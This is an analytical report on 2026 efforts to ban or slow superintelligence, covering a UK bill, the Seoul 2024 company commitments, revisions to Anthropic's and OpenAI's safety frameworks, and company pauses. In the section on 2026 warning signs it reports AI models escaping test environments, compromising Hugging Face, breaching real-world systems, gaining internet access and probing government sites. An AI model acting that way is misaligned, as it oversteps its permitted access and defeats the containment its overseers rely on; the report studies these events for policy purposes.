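Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies support a ban and have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another was Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future" and said he was not speaking for his employer.

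That disclaimer should be taken at face value, because neither endorsement commits OpenAI or Google to anything, and an engineer who signs does not control the training budget. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026, likewise could not commit the company to anything. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Fortune, 2026), but Anthropic did not change its position as a result.

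The 1,200 employees who signed the July statement are a much larger group, but they asked for the means to slow down, not for a ban. Counting them as supporters of a ban would greatly exaggerate its support inside the labs. The dissenters can make it harder for a company to claim that only outsiders are worried. They can also leave, which hurts a developer more than signing a statement does.

### Britain and the other middle powers

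Among middle powers (states with some international influence, but much less than the United States or China), the campaign for a ban has been especially visible in Britain. In January, a peer urged the government in a House of Lords debate to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Browne proposes the same order, with a domestic ban followed by a coalition of states that agree to prohibit the technology globally.

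On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Its stated purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom and to set up monitoring and controls. Sobel concedes that the bill may not deliver an international agreement by itself.

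Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to assemble "a coalition of the willing". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from all the main British parties of government and several others, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

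ControlAI claims that more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. Sobel, one of the 125, says they recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A politician could agree with that and still vote against a ban. The 70 who asked for the bill are the better measure of support for a ban, and they are a small minority of Parliament, which has 650 members in the Commons alone.

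*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. That left the bill with poor prospects, because backbenchers' bills very rarely become law. Its next debate was set for 13 November, according to Stan.

In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility must be taken seriously. In the autumn of 2026, one reason he gave for not legislating was that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

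In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit. A developer can also train outside Britain. Breese describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which the photo agency dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

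If, as Narayan's point about data centres suggests, nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, then Britain would give up very little by banning it and the ban would prevent very little. A coalition of similar states would have the same weakness unless it could influence the countries where frontier developers work. Its members might persuade others by example or make a treaty easier to join later, but their support is weak evidence of what the US or Chinese government would accept, because they have the least to give up.

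By late November the British government was more alarmed, though no closer to a ban. The AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it was already under way. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) makes a similar case for prohibition. In it, Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Such late evidence would also be a serious problem for any agreement that relies on detecting a threshold in time.

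Burnham had the letter published and told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He had spoken with Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, according to *Burnham* (Self, 2026). He then proposed an international compact with four principles: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it.

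## What did companies promise in Seoul in 2024, and did the promises hold?

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, each of sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the model's risks below thresholds the company had set in advance. The promise is in a short text called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced.

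The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 signatories. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two were from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), and two were from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai, which develops large language models in Beijing) had one each.

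### What the text requires

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples. It would continue developing and deploying its models only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risk below them, it would halt development and deployment.

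As written, the halt is strict. It covers development as well as deployment, has no time limit and makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But the company decides whether a halt is triggered, because it chooses the thresholds, assesses the model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments and other "trusted actors" may offer input on the thresholds, and the company should consider outside test results "as appropriate". Under the last paragraph, each company should explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks and checking that it keeps to its framework, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved.

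The Seoul commitments name no one to verify compliance and set no penalty for breaking them. They also let companies change their approach if they announce the change and give reasons. In the UK government's press release, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

An earlier pledge already gave some reason for doubt. Six months before Seoul, at the first AI summit, four major developers had agreed to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

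### Why rivals could sign the same page

Zhipu and OpenAI signed the same text but made no promises to each other. Each committed to respect its own thresholds, whether or not the other complies. The text refers companies to their own "home governments" for advice on thresholds and for sharing confidential information. Zhipu therefore never had to show anything to the US government, nor OpenAI to the Chinese government, whereas the draft treaty's joint inspections would require both to do so.

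Signing also didn't change which companies were ahead. A cap on computation would have stopped the leaders first, but a company that writes its own threshold can set it well above its current models. The only obligation with a deadline was to publish a document within nine months. The signatories got publicity immediately, in a press release that quoted approving statements from people at, or advising, thirteen of the sixteen companies, including Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, who called ensuring AI safety a "crucial responsibility".

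Yi Zeng, a Chinese scientist quoted in the same release, argued that thresholds "need to be interoperable", so that each company's precautions would protect others as well as itself. The Seoul commitments don't require this. All the signatories share a duty to stop, but each has its own condition for stopping. The commitments therefore fall between sixteen separate if-then commitments and a real conditional halt agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes their purpose modestly, as encouraging companies to identify red lines and plan what to do if a model crosses one.

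### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of companies with published safety frameworks. Its December 2025 report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named twelve. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had not signed in May 2024.

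Six signatories still had no framework on METR's list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The deadline seems to have motivated the other ten. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks within days of the Paris summit, and all ten appear to have had a framework out by the end of that month, though xAI's was only a draft. The number of original signatories with a framework did not rise after that.

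On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added names to its list of signatories, and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese companies, including MiniMax. Chinese developers were willing to endorse the text, but none was on METR's list that December, so by METR's count none had published a framework, the one thing the text required by a fixed date. A company may have published something that METR doesn't count as a framework, and several of the six were not training frontier models anyway. Zhipu's absence matters more, because its signature was the main evidence that the promise could extend to both American and Chinese companies.

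A company can also publish a weak framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and a young industry was always likely to score badly against standards from nuclear power or aviation. But SaferAI also found that nearly every framework failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development. This gap is harder to excuse because setting such thresholds was close to the central promise the companies made in Seoul.

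### Anthropic's rule before 2026

Anthropic has the longest record, having adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they advance faster than the company's safety procedures. Anthropic kept the promise in the second version, of October 2024, which it describes in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) as maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

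Over the same period, Anthropic loosened several of the rules around the promise. The second version of its policy doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold margin of computing power between tested models and the danger point, because nobody could predict such margins with confidence. It also turned a threshold on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, into a checkpoint that only prompted more tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

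Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and much less from theft by the few employees capable of it. It also made some rules stricter, adding thresholds for AI research and for state weapons programmes. In its review of the first year, it reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that others had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Zvi is less charitable in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The changelog is consistent with both accounts, because many of the changes came from real lessons about testing, and a company learns those lessons fastest when a rule starts to constrain it.

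On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### What version 3 changed about pausing

Anthropic says that under its old policy, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

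The two lists differ most for AI that automates AI research. Under the recommendations, a developer would make a strong argument that neither a malicious employee nor even a leading state could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself had no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plans at the same threshold include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and published reports with outside review. A company can carry out all of these substantial measures without stopping development.

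Some promises to delay survive in an appendix, which makes them depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current on 2 December, keeps the same terms:

| Anthropic's position when it has a highly capable model | Its promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
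| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor is close and cannot make that argument, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the first two. It describes a race against a careless or secretive rival, which is probably where a halt would be most valuable. It may also be the usual case, because the first two rows require good evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough.

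In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause at any time, and the current version of its policy adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. These statements give outsiders some indication of the company's intentions, but they don't commit it to pausing.

Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If one company stopped while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but said it wanted to prepare for it. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

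The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors and no regulator. Critics mainly object that Anthropic changed the promise after people had relied on it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In a second post, Zvi writes that many people had made important decisions based on the old promises. He thinks the company is now "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he also credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

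### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic defined the research threshold three times in less than five months. In February 2026, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, the company specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not just a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

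The current threshold is met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a company-wide doubling in the rate of progress, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms, the threshold requires two years' normal progress in one, or roughly an 81-fold improvement.

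Anthropic's models may have been close to this threshold by the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

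Five days later, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to declare the threshold met. The amendment, which Zinner quotes, based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and Anthropic's overall rate of progress. The policy did not require a halt in response. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But because Anthropic had close competitors, the policy seems to have permitted this pause without requiring it.

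In August, Zvi had written in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he expected a lab whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic instead announced the crossing based on a forecast, when it could have waited for the data. The weaker rule may partly explain this. The pressure Karnofsky described came from a policy under which a crossing could have forced Anthropic to stop alone. Under the new policy, a crossing leads to reports and research projects, which makes it much easier to admit.

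Anthropic's announcement supports GovAI's view that honesty is worth more than a commitment a company won't keep. But the announcement appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, and a company selling shares can be sued if its prospectus hides an important risk, so securities law may have encouraged candour as much as Anthropic's policy did. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

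Version 3 also brought in outside reviewers, who have been willing to disagree with the company. METR assessed the first report under the new policy in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, though METR did not find that the risk was high. The reviewers publish their opinions but have no power to stop a model.

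### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI kept its "high" and "critical" danger ratings, and an explicit halt clause, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, if a model became capable of recursive self-improvement, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met the critical standard. The threshold is demanding. A model would have to be a research agent better than human scientists, or produce a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

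The same revision lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

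Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 makes weaker commitments, both on halting development and on acting without rivals. When a model reaches a threshold, a governance body within the company must approve the case for its safety before general release. In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. A failed review would hold a model back, but unlike OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's does not explicitly require a halt to development. The company also states that its adoption of all the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them.

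By February 2026, all three companies had made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. The Seoul text has no such exception. A company could point out in its defense that the text allows approaches to change and allows thresholds to reflect "other relevant risk factors", which might include the risk that rivals create anyway. On a plain reading, though, a company that continues past its own threshold because a rival has done so breaks its Seoul promise, although nobody has the job of ruling on this.

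### Would a mutual or binding promise have held?

Anthropic said it abandoned its promise to pause because rivals might not pause too. A mutual agreement would remove that reason, and all three companies' clauses about rivals suggest that they would find a shared obligation easier to keep than one they held alone. The Seoul commitments did not test this, because no signatory's promise depended on anyone else's. Their record is therefore strong evidence against relying on a company to stop alone, but we can infer little from it about whether companies would stop together.

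A halt also faces obstacles other than rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A verified halt that included China would address only the first. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment, but its only threshold is what Anthropic's leaders believe.

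Measurement would also be a problem for a mutual agreement. Anthropic needed three definitions of one threshold, and then disagreed mildly with a friendly reviewer about whether its models had crossed it. Competitors in two rival countries would find it harder to agree on a definition and on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

A law could add the penalties that the Seoul text lacks, and several jurisdictions now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The effect of such laws depends on whether the law sets the threshold or lets the company set it. A law requiring companies to follow their own frameworks would have made little difference in February 2026, because Anthropic rewrote its rule before the rule required it to stop.

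## What did companies do when warning signs appeared in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced work several times, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run. Both companies made these decisions themselves, so the decisions are some evidence of what developers do when they see danger and nobody can order them to stop.

In June, Anthropic warned that AI could be designing and training its own successors within two years. It called on the main labs to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", lab employees asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter appeared on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatures and eventually had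 1,224. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request but pointed out that it was about preparing for later coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the request, according to a headline from The Information that The AI Daily Brief reproduced.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition covers both a three-week delay and a thirty-year ban, which may help explain why so many people could sign.

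Also in July, OpenAI said its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during testing, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

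### Did a threshold stop OpenAI?

OpenAI made its first pause in direct response to the Hugging Face incident. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 7 August, it determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability.

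OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both developments as reasons for a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for stronger security.

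A published threshold contributed to this slowdown. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra on preliminary evidence, much as Karnofsky recommends when a model nears a threshold. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of an if-then commitment delaying work on a frontier model.

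Managers still made most of the decisions. The framework calls for safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI chose how long to pause and which runs to include. Its leaders can also reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the finding. This case therefore doesn't resolve Habryka's doubts about capability tests, because there is no sign that the result made OpenAI do anything its leaders opposed.

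In August OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI was adding requirements, which makes the timing less suspicious than if it had been loosening them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under one new requirement, staff must pause a training run or evaluation if monitoring tools raise an alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers. The 30-minute rule is also an if-then commitment, but it is triggered by a model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

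The next pause followed another containment failure. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run. It later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Before resuming, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test its defences further.

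OpenAI paused because a safety assumption had failed, not because of a capability threshold, and restarted after a repair. This is conditional reasoning, but the phrase "subsequently decided" indicates that managers made the judgement after the event. When it announced the pause in late September, the company said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

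On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI seems to have used its own staff's judgement as the standard.

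OpenAI proposed a much stricter rule the same day in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Applied strictly, this would reverse the default, because each run would have to stop until the developer had made its safety case. A ban likewise treats missing evidence as a reason to stop. But OpenAI calls full safety cases "aspirational", and a developer that judges its own case can always accept it.

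The September pause produced some safety work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced that the company was resuming frontier training with stronger containment. OpenAI had used its best models to attack the new defences, and they found further weaknesses.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In August, Anthropic saw no need to join OpenAI in pausing. Axios reported that the company said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Less than four weeks later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down.

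In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he thought more capable models with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

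Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence later encouraged similar steps across the industry.

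In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

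Other company leaders quickly agreed. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026), and Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman had also backed the call. At a staff meeting shortly before the essay appeared, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, although Siddiqui notes that the labs might struggle to agree. A joint pause would have been much closer to a conditional halt agreement than anything in Amodei's first step, but none appears to have followed.

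### Why slow down but not stop?

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He says this pacing does not mean halting training.

Of Amodei's three reasons for rejecting a pause, his belief that developers can build AI safely best explains why he would slow down but not stop. In his second essay, he says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the idea that it is fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". If so, extra time reduces the risk because developers can use it to take more care, and they can reach the benefits without stopping.

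Amodei also believes that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in them. A company that stopped would probably lose some of this influence. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

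This is a good argument for slowing down now, but it also supports a pause. Researchers could study today's models just as well if nobody were training new ones, and if those models really are a gold mine, that work could last a long time. Amodei's case against stopping therefore relies mostly on China and on his confidence that safe development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the second point without arguing for it, and adds that Anthropic's strategy could not be justified without that claim.

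### Ninety days in law, fourteen in practice

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. It sets out five principles for American legislation, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes at length:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
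2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The law would pace the frontier of AI more generally.

Amodei would also let a government regulator impose a conditional halt by blocking the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process. Lifland reports that Amodei sees more promise in "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if they lack matching safeguards than in limiting the computation that companies spend on AI research.

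Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule applies without a finding that the model is dangerous. It is more like a very short ban, except that it expires without anyone having to prove the model safe. This avoids much of the argument over thresholds, although someone still has to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

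As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, which applies after it trains each model that "advances the frontier". The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would postpone it further if necessary.

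*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company then had. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, and he does not cite the research threshold that Anthropic had declared met on 10 November. Anthropic waited because it judged its safeguards inadequate, much as an if-then commitment would require, but it chose the standard at the time rather than in advance.

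Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress gives some idea of how much these measures would delay. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the longer wait is assumed to start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
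| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The model's estimate and Amodei's view could both be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

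One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause that their chief executive had announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could help settle such questions if they can publish what they find.

### Is slowing down enough?

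Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 km/h, though he considered it sensible to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85 km/h. If we are six model generations away from losing control, and no progress happens during each wait, waiting 14 days per generation would delay that loss by 84 days.

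On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed legal wait would gain much more time, between 360 and 540 days. But progress would not stop during each wait, because companies could continue their research with older models. This is probably one reason Lifland's estimates are lower. By those estimates, even the legal wait would gain less than half a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could make a great difference. An agency could lengthen the wait, and Amodei's other measures might add more time, but he has not shown how the total would reach a year.

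Amodei's defenders reply that a company that stops alone may leave the race to a less careful one. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes for example that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does, so stopping alone would lower the chance. The conclusion depends on those two numbers, but nobody knows how to measure them, and a company has an incentive to estimate them in its own favour. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a dramatic halt by one company would persuade governments to stop the others.

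Häggström wants that dramatic halt because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Scott Alexander had defended the Statement on Superintelligence but argued against SURA, so supporting a ban that applies to everyone does not imply supporting a halt by one company alone.

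Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

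### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracted this accusation.

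There are some reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's motives. Rich companies can more easily pay for risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and a limit on the pace of development could keep the leading companies in their current order. Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic's June call for others to slow down came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading when the second essay appeared. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about his motives.

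The details of Amodei's plan fit the accusation of regulatory capture less well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak federal law that replaced stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states may exceed, and he says compliance should not shield a company from liability, as Mowshowitz quotes him. He would also give the government power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. Small companies would escape most of the duties he proposes, which fall on frontier developers. Anthropic might still benefit from the rules, but so might the public, and legislators can judge each rule without knowing Amodei's motives.

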